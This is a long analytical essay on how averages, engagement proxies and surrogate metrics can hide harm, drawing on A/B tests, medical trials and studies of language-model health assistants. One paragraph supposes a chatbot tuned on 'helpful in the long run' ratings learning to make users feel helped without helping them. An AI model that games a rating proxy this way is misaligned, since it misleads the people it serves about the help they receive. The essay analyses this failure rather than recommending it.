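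Measuring welfare directly would reveal the loss in this example, but the mean can still hide harm. If the 3 per cent lose 30 units instead of 50, the mean rises by 0.07. Whether a small benefit to many people justifies a serious loss to a few is a moral question, and anyone who looks only at the mean assumes that it does in this case. The median is even less help because it reflects only the person in the middle, who gains 1 in every version of the example.

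It also matters whether the product harms the same people each time. A fault might affect a fixed 3 per cent of users, perhaps those with a particular illness, and nobody else. If it instead affects a random 3 per cent of users each day, about 60 per cent of all users will have experienced it at least once after 30 days. The daily average is the same in both cases, but the remedies are likely to differ.

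*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) simulates a case in which the average improves but many people end up worse off. In the simulation, 250 city residents choose somewhere to go after work, such as a café or a museum, and can follow suggestions from a recommender. The net value of an outing is the benefit of the activity minus the cost of getting there. The recommender knows reasonably well what people enjoy but gives too little weight to their travel costs.

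Recommendations raised the average value of an outing from 0.052 to 0.089. The researchers could run the same city with and without the recommender, so they also compared each resident's two outings. The recommender left 43.8 per cent of residents better off and 39.7 per cent worse off. Those who were worse off lost 0.387 on average, about ten times the average gain across all residents.

Some of this harm was unavoidable. An imaginary recommender that knew exactly what everyone wanted still left 27.8 per cent of residents worse off, partly because of traffic. The average gain is also uncertain, since it was smaller than the usual variation between runs of the simulation, and the residents were not real people. But a simulation can compare the same person's evening with and without a recommendation. Nobody can observe both outcomes in real life, although an ordinary A/B test can estimate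 the average difference between two groups.

A test can show which groups gained. LinkedIn's new ranking system raised time spent by 2.10 per cent overall. The increase was 2.38 per cent for daily users, 1.84 for weekly users and 0.82 for monthly users, with no significant effect on new users. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* doesn't report harm to any of these groups, but the overall figure mainly describes people who already used the site a lot. Heavy users also contribute the most minutes, so the total can rise even if a larger number of occasional users cut back.

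Averages can also hide which mistakes an upgrade corrects. A model that goes from 90 right answers in 100 to 92 may have fixed two errors, or it may have fixed six and introduced four. Users who relied on those four answers now have a worse product. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) looked at cases that every available model got wrong, so switching to a competitor wouldn't help. When models improved, they consistently improved less on these cases. On one dataset, a model's overall error fell by 2.5 per cent, but it made no net progress on these cases.

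### Who is in the average?

An average can also change because different people are in it. Suppose a product has 50 heavy users and 50 light users, and an update makes it less appealing to everyone.

| | Users before | Minutes each before | Users after | Minutes each after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 50 | 60 | 50 | 58 |
| Light users | 50 | 10 | 20 | 9 |
| All active users | 100 | 35 | 70 | 44 |

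Average minutes per active user rise from 35 to 44, even though 30 of the original 100 users have left and everyone who stays uses the product less. Total use falls from 3,500 minutes to 3,080, or from 35 to 30.8 minutes per original user. The people who left may be better off without the product, but the higher average isn't evidence that the update improved it.

This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that appears in every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. It often arises because the mix of groups has changed. Here, heavy users went from half of active users to almost three-quarters. Sessions per user, the measure Bing's team favoured, can mislead in the same way if people who stop visiting are no longer counted.

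Dmitriev and colleagues describe a case of the paradox in the other direction at Bing. The team was testing a new ranking method and divided users by whether they had seen "deeplinks", the extra links that sometimes appear under a website's main result. Sessions per user rose in both groups, but did not rise significantly across all users combined.

The new method had stopped showing deeplinks to some people, which moved them from the group that saw deeplinks to the group that didn't. Suppose three people see deeplinks and have 8, 8 and 5 sessions, and two people don't and have 2 each. The group averages are 7 and 2. If the person with 5 sessions stops seeing deeplinks, the averages rise to 8 and 3, even though nobody is searching more.

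Breaking results down by group is therefore safe only if the change being tested can't affect who belongs to each group. A team can use groups fixed before the test, such as country or past use, and check that each makes up the same share of users under both versions. At Bing, the shares differed, which showed that the apparent gains weren't real.

Looking at many groups also produces false findings, because at the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one group in 20 will seem to have changed by chance alone. A team that keeps dividing its users to find a group that benefited will usually find one. Someone searching for a harmed group will get false alarms just as easily, so a surprising result needs a second test.

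An average can also change because different events are counted, even when the people are the same. MSN once tested opening links in a new browser tab, and its home page appeared to load 8.3 per cent more slowly. Previously, people who finished an article pressed the back button, and the home page reloaded quickly because the browser had kept a copy. When articles opened in a new tab, the home page stayed open, so these quick reloads no longer happened. If someone used to have one load of 3 seconds and another of 1 second, the average was 2 seconds. Without the quick load, the average is 3 seconds, even though the person waits 1 second less in total.

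In another MSN test, moving a block of links higher up the page increased views of the block by 200 per cent and clicks on it by 74 per cent, so the share of views that led to a click fell by 40 per cent. Clicks on the page as a whole hardly changed, and revenue rose because the block earned more than the links it displaced. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this a good result, but the figures don't show whether readers were better served.

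Data-cleaning software can remove the wrong people. When MSN added four slides to its home page slideshow, engagement seemed to fall. Some people had viewed so many slides that a filter mistook them for bots and excluded them. After Microsoft corrected the filter, the test showed a large increase in engagement. A product could similarly appear to improve if the records of the people it served worst were missing.

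Averaging over time can hide a short-lived effect. Microsoft's Edge browser showed some users a message suggesting that they add a favourite site to their new-tab page. Over four weeks, clicks on favourite sites rose by 2.07 per cent, but almost all of the gain came from the visit in which people saw the message, with no significant effect on later visits. The team had been considering more such messages, which would have interrupted people repeatedly for little lasting benefit.

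### Adding up a scorecard

Companies often combine several metrics into a single score so that they can compare versions of a product. Suppose an update improves nine metrics by 2 points each and worsens a tenth by 10. The average change is

(9 × 2 − 10) / 10 = +0.8

With equal weights, the score goes up whether the tenth metric measures the colour of the buttons or the accuracy of medical advice. If the other metrics each keep a weight of 1, the update fails once the tenth has a weight above 1.8. People choose these weights by judgement, as they do in a feed's ranking formula, and the final score doesn't show those choices.

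The number of similar metrics can also decide the result. If the nine that improved are clicks, visits, minutes and other measures of engagement, they may all reflect the same change in behaviour. Counting them as a single gain of 2 and averaging that with the loss of 10 gives −4 instead of +0.8. A team can tilt the score towards engagement without meaning to, because it is easier to find nine ways to measure engagement than nine ways to measure the accuracy of advice.

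Microsoft's teams compute hundreds of metrics for an experiment but use only a handful to decide whether to launch. Dmitriev and colleagues prefer one main measure of success, which can be a composite. They keep guardrail metrics, such as loading time, separate. Other metrics help check whether the data can be trusted or explain why the main measure changed. In the example, a guardrail on the tenth metric would stop the update regardless of the other nine.

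Guardrails usually allow small losses, since almost any new feature makes a page a little slower. But these losses can add up. If 50 updates pass the test and each makes the product 0.5 per cent slower, it ends up 28 per cent slower. That is close to the slowdown that reduced bookings at Booking.com, but no single A/B test would show it, because each compares the product only with the previous version. The separate changes in OpenAI's April 2025 update may have added up in a similar way.

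## Can a better proxy be found, and how is it checked?

A guardrail can stop a harmful update only if somebody has found a good measure of the harm. Medical researchers have looked for such measures for decades, because outcomes such as survival can take years to observe. They often judge a treatment by a surrogate, an early measurement, such as tumour size, that stands in for the final outcome. Much of the theory that technology companies use to check their proxies comes from this work.

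### A good test result and more deaths

Some people who survive a heart attack have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Doctors hoped that drugs that suppress these beats would also prevent sudden deaths. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this idea by randomly assigning patients to a drug or a placebo. The trial included only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the drugs already worked by the surrogate measure, the number of extra beats.

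The investigators stopped using two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. If they had counted only extra heartbeats, they would have judged both drugs a success. In the final figures, reported by Journal Watch, 63 of the 755 patients taking these drugs died over an average of ten months (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5 per cent). Disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 people in the drug groups and 16 in the placebo groups.

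### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this kind of failure the surrogate paradox. In this paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even with surrogates that meet the statistical criteria other researchers had proposed.

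An invented news feed shows how. Suppose that

welfare = clicks − 5 × clickbait

and that a redesign gives every reader 2 more clicks and 1 unit of clickbait, where the old feed had none. An A/B test compares three readers of each version.

| | Light reader | Average reader | Heavy reader | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old feed: clicks | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Old feed: welfare | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| New feed: clicks | 6 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
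| New feed: welfare | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The redesign raises clicks by 2 but lowers welfare by 3, because it also affects readers in a way that clicks don't measure. An analyst who looked at either group alone would miss this and conclude that clicks are an excellent proxy, since within each group every extra click goes with one more unit of welfare.

The paradox can occur without such a side effect. Suppose an extra session on an app raises a casual user's welfare by 2 units and lowers a heavy user's by 1, and there are equal numbers of each. An extra session then raises welfare by 0.5 units on average. An update gives heavy users 3 more sessions each and casual users 1 fewer. Sessions rise by 1 per user on average, but each heavy user loses 3 units of welfare and each casual user loses 2. The update affects welfare only through sessions, but it adds sessions for the users they harm and removes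 them for the users they help.

In 2013 the statistician Tyler VanderWeele showed that a treatment can improve a surrogate measure and still worsen the outcome it stands in for, even when the two are positively linked (recounted in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, 2026). Other researchers have since found testable conditions that rule out this paradox. Some have calculated limits on the share of people who could be harmed despite a good surrogate result.

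### Predicting the long run from the short run

Most online experiments last two weeks or less, although companies care about what happens months later. Many now try to bridge the gap with a surrogate index, a forecast of the long-term outcome that combines several short-term ones. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *The Surrogate Index*. It uses an experiment that has only short-term results so far, along with older records that contain both short-term and long-term outcomes. The steps are:

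1. Use the older records to fit a formula that predicts the long-term outcome from the short-term ones.
2. Apply the formula to everyone in the experiment.
3. Compare the average prediction for people who got the treatment with the average for those who didn't.

Suppose an experiment finds that smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the older records, each extra point in maths goes with a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the chance of finishing school, and each extra point in reading with a rise of 0.25. The estimated effect of smaller classes on the chance of finishing school is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25, or 2.5 percentage points.

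This works under three assumptions. First, chance must decide who gets the treatment, at least among people with the same background. Second, the treatment must affect the long-term outcome only through the short-term outcomes, which is called surrogacy. Surrogacy fails if smaller classes also make pupils more confident, and confidence helps them finish school without raising their scores. Third, the same short-term results must lead to the same long-term outcomes in the experiment as in the older records, which is called comparability.

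The redesigned news feed violates surrogacy because a reader with 6 clicks has a welfare of 6 on the old feed but 1 on the new one. An index based on clicks would therefore forecast a gain of 2 when welfare actually falls by 3. Adding clickbait to the index would correct the forecast, but only if the older records include readers who saw different amounts of it. The company could not discover the problem from the data the method uses, because neither dataset records both the treatment and the long-term outcome.

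Athey and colleagues therefore tested the index on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and tried to predict them using records from three other sites. A year and a half of data on employment, earnings and aid payments was enough to predict the programme's long-term effect closely. They suggest building a library of indices, each checked against several programmes of the same type.

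Comparability and surrogacy are both hard to defend online. Someone with a lot of free time will use an app heavily both this week and next month, so the two are correlated even if increasing this week's use doesn't increase next month's. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that ignoring such hidden causes leads companies to overestimate long-term effects. A change could even raise engagement at first and lower retention later.

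### What past experiments can teach

A company that has run many long experiments can check a proxy more directly. For each experiment, it compares the effect on the proxy after two weeks with the effect on the long-term outcome.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) checked a proxy for the long-term effects of changes to Netflix's recommendation algorithms. It used the first 14 days of each test to predict the result at 63 days, then compared the prediction with the actual result. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 per cent of the time. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79 per cent of the changes had no significant effect at 63 days, so a rule that always predicted "no effect" would have been right about 79 per cent of the time.

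The figures for successful changes are more informative. The forecast identified 65 per cent of the changes that deserved a launch on the 63-day results. Of the changes it recommended launching, 79 per cent deserved it, and none of the others was significantly harmful by the company's measure. Zhang and colleagues argue that a company can make up for the missed successes by running about 53 per cent more tests, which is feasible when each takes two weeks instead of two months. But the long-term outcome was somewhat easier to predict because it was a daily average over all 63 days, including the first 14 days that the forecast was based on, which make up 22 per cent of the period.

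Comparing effects across experiments can also create a false link between a proxy and a long-term outcome. Suppose 100 experiments each test a change that does nothing. In some of them, chance will put keener users in the group that gets the change, and those users will click more in the first week and visit more in the eighth. The measured effects on clicks and later visits will then be correlated across the 100 experiments, and clicks will look like a good proxy. One remedy is to split each experiment's users in half at random and measure the effect on clicks in one half and on visits in the other, so that the same chance imbalance can't affect both measurements.

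*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence against both surrogacy and comparability in 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. Its method predicts a new experiment's effect on day 55 using only past experiments whose daily effects resembled the new one's over the first 20 days. Netflix also selects past tests for their similarity to future ones, and it compared launch rules on 123 such tests before adopting a new proxy (*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, 2025).

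A useful proxy must respond quickly enough for a short test to detect a change, but *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) reports that more sensitive proxies tend to track the long-term goal less well. Clicks, for example, respond to almost any change, including those that make no lasting difference.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that an effect seldom changes from positive to negative over time, or the reverse, so a short test usually points in the right direction. Reversals were more common with changes to content quality, aggressive attempts to make money from game players, and some price changes. Published evidence is scarce because few companies run long experiments. The experts also agreed that the simplest proxy, the short-term effect on the same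 metric one cares about in the long term, is often hard to beat. It can do poorly when the outcome is a rare event, such as a travel booking, or when the product is new.

The long-term outcomes in all these online studies are things companies want, such as daily users, viewing and revenue. A proxy that predicts viewing two months ahead may not predict whether people are glad they watched. To validate a proxy for welfare, a company would have to measure welfare in its experiments too.

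### Finding the users for whom a proxy misleads

Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, proposes a score for proxies that also reflects how they behave within particular groups of users. It combines three numbers, each between 0 and 1:

- C measures how closely the proxy's effects correlate with the long-term effects across past tests. A value of 0.5 means no correlation.
- D is the share of tests in which the two effects have the same sign.
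- F is the share of user segments that are "fragile", meaning that the proxy moved one way in that segment while the long-term outcome for all users moved the other way.

reliability = 0.6C + 0.2D + 0.2(1 − F)

Amudala tried the method on 80 simulated A/B tests, 50 made from advertising data and 30 from a video service. The best proxies for advertising scored 0.80, with C = 0.71, D = 1 and F = 0.13. One of the best for video scored 0.62, with C = 0.61, D = 0.97 and F = 0.68. It gave the right overall answer in 97 per cent of the video tests, but more than two-thirds of the segments were fragile.

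These results are weak evidence of how well the method would work at a real company. In the simulations, the long-term effect was positive in all 50 advertising tests and in 29 of the 30 video tests, so launching everything would have done as well as using the proxy. The advertising tests were also random slices of a single trial, so the differences between them were due to chance. PROXIMA picked the same proxies as a simple correlation would have. It also doesn't correct for the fact that, with many small segments, the effect will change sign in some of them by chance.

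PROXIMA's definition of a fragile segment can also miss segments where the proxy is misleading and flag ones where it is accurate. Suppose a change improves retention overall, but heavy users watch more and then leave. Watch time, the proxy, is misleading for these users, but PROXIMA doesn't flag them because their watch time moved in the same direction as overall retention. If heavy users instead watch less and leave, PROXIMA flags them, even though watch time was right. Amudala chose this definition because a team usually sees only the proxy for each segment and wants to know whether it supports the overall decision. To find the segments where a proxy is misleading, a team would have to compare it with the long-term outcome in the same segment, which takes more data.

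### Why an old success may not carry over

Validation shows how a proxy behaved under the changes a company has already tried. The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop generally agreed that an index works well only for experiments of the same class as those it was learned from, so one learned from notification tests could be very misleading about a new ranking algorithm. The index can also go out of date as the notifications change.

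Teams also have few long-term results for harmful changes, because they usually end a test early if the result is clearly bad. They then have to assume that a proxy detects harm as well as it detects benefits.

A more basic problem is that adopting a proxy affects which changes a company makes to its product. One workshop participant described a company that finds that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but users are now returning because of the notification rather than out of interest, so their activity on day 7 may no longer predict their activity on day 60.

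Even an honest team can choose harmful launches using a proxy that passes validation. Suppose the team has 1,000 ideas, of which 950 raise the proxy by 1 point and help users, and 50 raise it by 3 points and harm them. On a random sample of ideas, the proxy is right 95 per cent of the time, which would pass most validation tests. But if the team launches the ten ideas that raise the proxy most, all ten will harm users. Reward models have the same problem, because their accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't limit how wrong they can be about the answers they score highest.

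### Asking people and rating quality

A company can use other measures, such as user surveys, instead of refining its engagement metrics. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* draws on a workshop with seven large platforms, five of which already used surveys about individual posts, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" Platforms show these surveys to a random sample of users, so the answers don't come mainly from the small group who like and comment the most.

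As with YouTube's star ratings, a model has to estimate most of the answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the model explains only about 4 per cent of the variation. The wording also matters, because most people give posts 4 or 5 out of 5, and "worth your time" is too easy a standard to separate good posts from excellent ones very well. For this reason, YouTube once offered mostly superlatives as answer options, with "absolutely outstanding" at the top.

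Even rough predictions can improve a feed. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. In another Facebook analysis, a model predicted dislikes, partly from people clicking the X on a post. It raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3 per cent and reduced viral inflammatory posts by 8 to 10 per cent.

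Platforms also score the quality of posts directly, using paid raters or software. Ranking by these scores can reduce use at first and increase it later. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. Facebook ran the opposite experiment, removing some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month they were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. Sigerson and colleagues report a similar pattern when Facebook sent people only relevant notifications. Time spent fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year.

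These results weaken the argument that a company must choose between quality and growth. They don't show that people were better off, since use after two years measures welfare no better than use after two weeks.

Direct evidence on wellbeing is less encouraging. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its change to "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in general wellbeing between people with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. The share of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction with Facebook rose by 0.5 per cent. Hiding like counts on Instagram reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2 per cent but did not affect general wellbeing.

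Ranking changes typically move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. An A/B test needs about 6,300 survey answers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 at the usual threshold for significance, and about 157,000 for an effect of 0.01. Companies can more easily detect changes in specific experiences, such as unwanted messages from strangers. They can also concentrate on the people most at risk. Videos about dieting may be dangerous to someone with an eating disorder even if they are harmless to most viewers, so researchers at YouTube tried to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the 5 per cent of users who saw the most of it.

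### Re-ranking feeds from the outside

Researchers no longer need a platform's permission to try a different target. In the ten-day experiment on X that changed people's feelings about the other political party, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to intercept each participant's feed. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms, and the software moved them up or down before the page appeared. According to Northeastern University, researcher Chenyan Jia said the team removed no posts, to avoid concerns about censorship.

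In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended this technique to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers. One alternative promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another did the same while also demoting insults and outrage. The other three added, respectively, reliable news, political posts that challenged stereotypes, and posts that both Republicans and Democrats would probably value.

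| Outcome, all five alternatives combined | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hostility between parties (index) | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Positive experiences on the platforms (index) | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Wellbeing | no significant effect |

The increase on X suggests that its own algorithm wasn't getting as much of people's time as possible, though people often assume that companies' algorithms do. If an outsider's browser extension can raise time spent while reducing hostility, X could have improved both.

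But adding news also slightly worsened the experiences participants reported, by 0.068 standard deviations, while reducing hostility by 0.044. The feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced hostility by almost as much, 0.042, without significantly worsening reported experiences. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news is unpleasant to read and that the added posts may have displaced some that people valued. Anyone who measured only political hostility would have missed the worse experiences, just as a company that measures only time spent misses other ways its feed leaves users worse off.

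The effects might be larger if a platform adopted such a feed for everyone. The extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media on their phones, and it couldn't change what creators posted. But creators who know that a classifier rewards compassion may learn to write posts that merely sound compassionate.

### If every replacement is also a proxy

Survey answers, quality scores and measures of hostility are all proxies too, and optimising any of them could bring back the original problem. People may give five stars to a video that flatters them. A chatbot tuned to be rated "helpful in the long run" could learn to make its users feel helped, whether or not it helps them.

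The objection is correct, but some proxies are still better than others. A considered rating the next day can reflect regret, which a click cannot. Companies can also reduce the damage from an imperfect proxy in several ways.

They can use several measures whose errors are different. If each of n measures has an error variance of 1, and each pair of errors has a correlation of r, their average has an error variance of

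r + (1 − r)/n

Averaging ten equally noisy engagement metrics whose errors correlate at r = 0.8 leaves 82% of the error variance of a single metric. Averaging two equally noisy measures with unrelated errors leaves 50%. A company therefore gains more by adding one survey or fact check to its click metrics than by adding nine more click metrics. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the measures share, such as missing bad medical advice that sounds convincing. Keeping at least one good measure out of the target also helps, because nobody then has an incentive to raise it and it can still serve as a check.

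Guardrails deal with harms people can name in advance. A limit on clickbait would have stopped the redesigned news feed, however many clicks it gained. Amudala recommends separate guardrails for segments where a proxy has proved unreliable. A guardrail is a proxy too, but the company only has to keep it from getting worse, which puts less pressure on it than maximising it would. A team that is always close to the limit will still look for ways around it.

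Companies can also optimise less. In models of overoptimisation, the early gains are usually real and the harm comes later, so stopping partway can keep much of the benefit. One way to do this is to choose at random from the top-scoring tenth of items. Suppose one of 1,000 videos is seriously harmful but gets the highest score. A feed that always picks the top scorer will pick that video, while a feed that picks at random from the top 100 has a 1 per cent chance of picking it.

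If a system chooses at random from the top-scoring fraction q of items, any harm can be at most 1/q times as common as it would be if the system chose at random from all of them. With q = 0.1 the limit is ten times, however badly the score misjudges the harmful items. However, a video feed that chooses this way also passes over many of the best videos. If creators respond to the ranking by making more harmful videos, choosing at random from the whole pool would show more of them, so the limit rises too. The limit also applies to each choice separately, so a person who watches 200 videos a day may still see many harmful ones.

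The proxy doesn't show when to stop optimising it, so a team has to pause now and then to check the result against something it hasn't been optimising, such as interviews, expert reviews or tests of what users have learned.

Finally, companies can revise the target as its flaws appear. YouTube moved from clicks to watch time and then to watch time that viewers rated highly, and Facebook reduced the weight of the angry face to zero. Revision works only if somebody is looking for the flaws, and Facebook took about three years to make that change. A company can also drop a measure because it has become inconvenient. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose its survey question about whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers agreed with its existing measures of misinformation. Such agreement makes a new measure easier to defend, but the new measure may share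 the old ones' mistakes.

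## How is the whole product tested?

Any measure that a company adds to its scorecard is another proxy, so at some point the company has to give people the finished product and find out how they get on. There is no standard procedure for this. A sensible one has six steps, in this order:

| Step | What it catches | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the outcome for people before choosing metrics | Success declared on whichever number went up | Agreement on what the product is for |
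| 2. Test the exact combination that will ship | Changes that do harm only together | A pause while every team stops making changes |
| 3. Measure what users achieve, as well as what the model can do | Good answers that people don't obtain or don't use | Recruiting and paying people |
| 4. Follow users over time | Slow harms, and gains that wear off | Months of waiting |
| 5. Look at subgroups and at those who left | Harm hidden in an average | Larger samples and more false alarms |
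| 6. Let qualitative evidence block a launch | Problems that no metric covers | Delays to some good launches |

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics of an AI system that advises clinicians while they write up a consultation. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the system. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was whether the patient's treatment failed within 14 days.

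Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the consultations preferred those with AI. The odds of an appropriate treatment plan, for example, were 1.71 times as high. But treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the group without it. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers found a small advantage for the AI, but it could easily have been due to chance. If they had chosen the quality of the written plans as their outcome, they would have reported a clear success. Instead, they found that the AI improved the written plans and that any benefit to patients within two weeks was probably modest.

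### Changes that do harm only together

Suppose two teams each propose a change to the same chatbot. The table shows how much each version changes users' welfare compared with the current product.

| | Without change B | With change B |
|---|---|---|
| Without change A | 0 | +1 |
| With change A | +1 | −2 |

Each team tests its own change and finds a gain of 1. The company launches both, expecting a gain of 2, and users end up 2 worse off. The interaction between the changes is the difference between the actual and expected results:

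−2 − (1 + 1) = −4

Large companies run many A/B tests on the same users at once, so some people will already have had both changes, but the teams may still misread the results. For example, A might add 1 for people without B and subtract 3 for people with it, while B's effect depends on A in the same way. If each change goes to a random half of users, each has a measured effect of (1 − 3)/2 = −1, and both teams would drop a change that would have helped on its own. If each change goes to only 10 per cent of users, each has a measured effect of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6, and both teams would launch their changes.

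*Multi-Experiment Analysis* (Hosseini, 2026) describes two overlapping LinkedIn experiments on a page that leads to paid subscriptions, one testing new wording and the other a new layout. When the layout experiment was analysed alone, the best layout raised conversions by 26.2 per cent. But that figure was an average across people who saw different wordings, and after the launch everyone would see the same one. Hosseini's method instead compares people who saw the same pair of versions. Compared with the original page, the new layout alone raised conversions by 48.6 per cent, the best new wording alone by 62.3 per cent, and the two together by 96.0 per cent. LinkedIn transformed the figures before publication, so the pattern matters more than the sizes. The combined gain was smaller than the sum of the separate gains, but the combination was still the best version, and LinkedIn launched it.

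Companies disagree about how much interactions between changes matter. Microsoft considers them "rare enough" that its teams can usually ignore them, and Hosseini agrees that most are small. But *The Critical Challenge of using Large-scale Digital Experiment Platforms for Scientific Discovery* (Abbasi, Somanchi and Kelley, 2024) reports that interactions at a major e-commerce company often made changes look better than they were. A team can reasonably ignore interactions between two changes on different pages, but has more reason to worry when both affect the same behaviour.

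If a combination of changes does harm, the company also has to decide whose change to blame. *Fair Effect Attribution in Parallel Online Experiments* (Buchholz, Stein and colleagues, 2022) proposes using Shapley values, which average what each change adds over every possible order of adding the changes. In the example, A adds 1 if it comes first and −3 if it comes second, so its share is the average, −1. B's share is also −1, so together they account for the whole loss of 2.

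### Too many combinations to test

Testing every combination of changes soon becomes impossible. *Policy-Aware Design of Large-Scale Factorial Experiments* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a checkout page with 10 colours, 5 payment flows, 6 pop-ups and 4 layouts, which makes 1,200 versions. Twenty changes that can each be on or off make 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, versions.

Statisticians traditionally test a selected fraction of the combinations and assume that most interactions are negligible. Wen and colleagues find that assumption hard to justify for digital products. They assume instead that a few underlying patterns drive the results, which lets them predict how untested combinations would perform. In a simulation built from shopping data, their method picked better product bundles than simpler methods did. However, it looks for the combination with the highest score, and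 searching more combinations makes it easier to find one that scores well because of a flaw in the metric.

A team that only wants to know whether its next release is safe can run far fewer tests. It compares the full bundle with the current product and, if the bundle does worse, tests it again with each change removed in turn. With 20 changes, that takes at most 22 versions: the current product, the bundle, and 20 bundles with one change missing. In the two-change example, the bundle scores −2, and removing either change raises the score to +1. This method fails if two changes each cause the harm independently, because removing one leaves the other in place. The team then has to remove several changes at once.

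Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a search for causes in April 2026, after users complained that the company's programming assistant had got worse. One cause was a new instruction telling the model to keep its messages short. It had passed weeks of internal tests. Engineers then ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the model's standing instructions to see what each one did, and one test showed a 3 per cent drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after launching it and concluded that it had done harm in combination with other changes to the instructions.

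Another cause was a bug that kept deleting the assistant's earlier reasoning. Staff had trouble reproducing it, partly because an unrelated experiment was running only on internal versions. The company now plans to have more of its staff use exactly the version the public gets.

### The model knows, but the user doesn't find out

The largest gaps between a component score and a user's result may come from the conversation. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what they should do. Doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three language models or to a control group, whose members could use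 whatever they normally would. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups provided 600 answers.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often someone or something named at least one relevant condition.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
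| Model, in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Information got lost at two points. First, the models named a relevant condition less often in conversation, in part because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete. Second, many users failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and only about a third were correct.

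The control group's odds of naming conditions correctly were 1.76 times those of people using a model. The models alone were right about what to do next 56.3 per cent of the time. People using them were right less than 44.2 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group.

Tests without real users would not have predicted this. The models sometimes scored above 80 per cent on medical licensing exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20 per cent. Bean and colleagues also replaced the users with a language model playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, but they did well on different scenarios than real people did.

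The participants were not ill, and they may have tried less hard than someone with real chest pain would. The models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. Newer models may ask better questions, so the gap could be much larger or smaller today, but finding out would require another test with users.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) suggests that the gap arises because exam questions present a patient's complaint as an orderly list of symptoms, when producing that list is much of a doctor's work. In an older study that the paper cites, doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's own account matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 patients.

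A test's phrasing also affects its results when no users are involved. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's health service from outside the company. The service advised waiting 24 to 48 hours for a medical evaluation in more than half of the cases that needed an emergency department. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partially repeated the test on several models, using both exam-style questions and messages like those a patient might write, and found that the measured failure rate depended on the format. Neither study shows how often real patients would have stayed at home.

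### Trials that found gains

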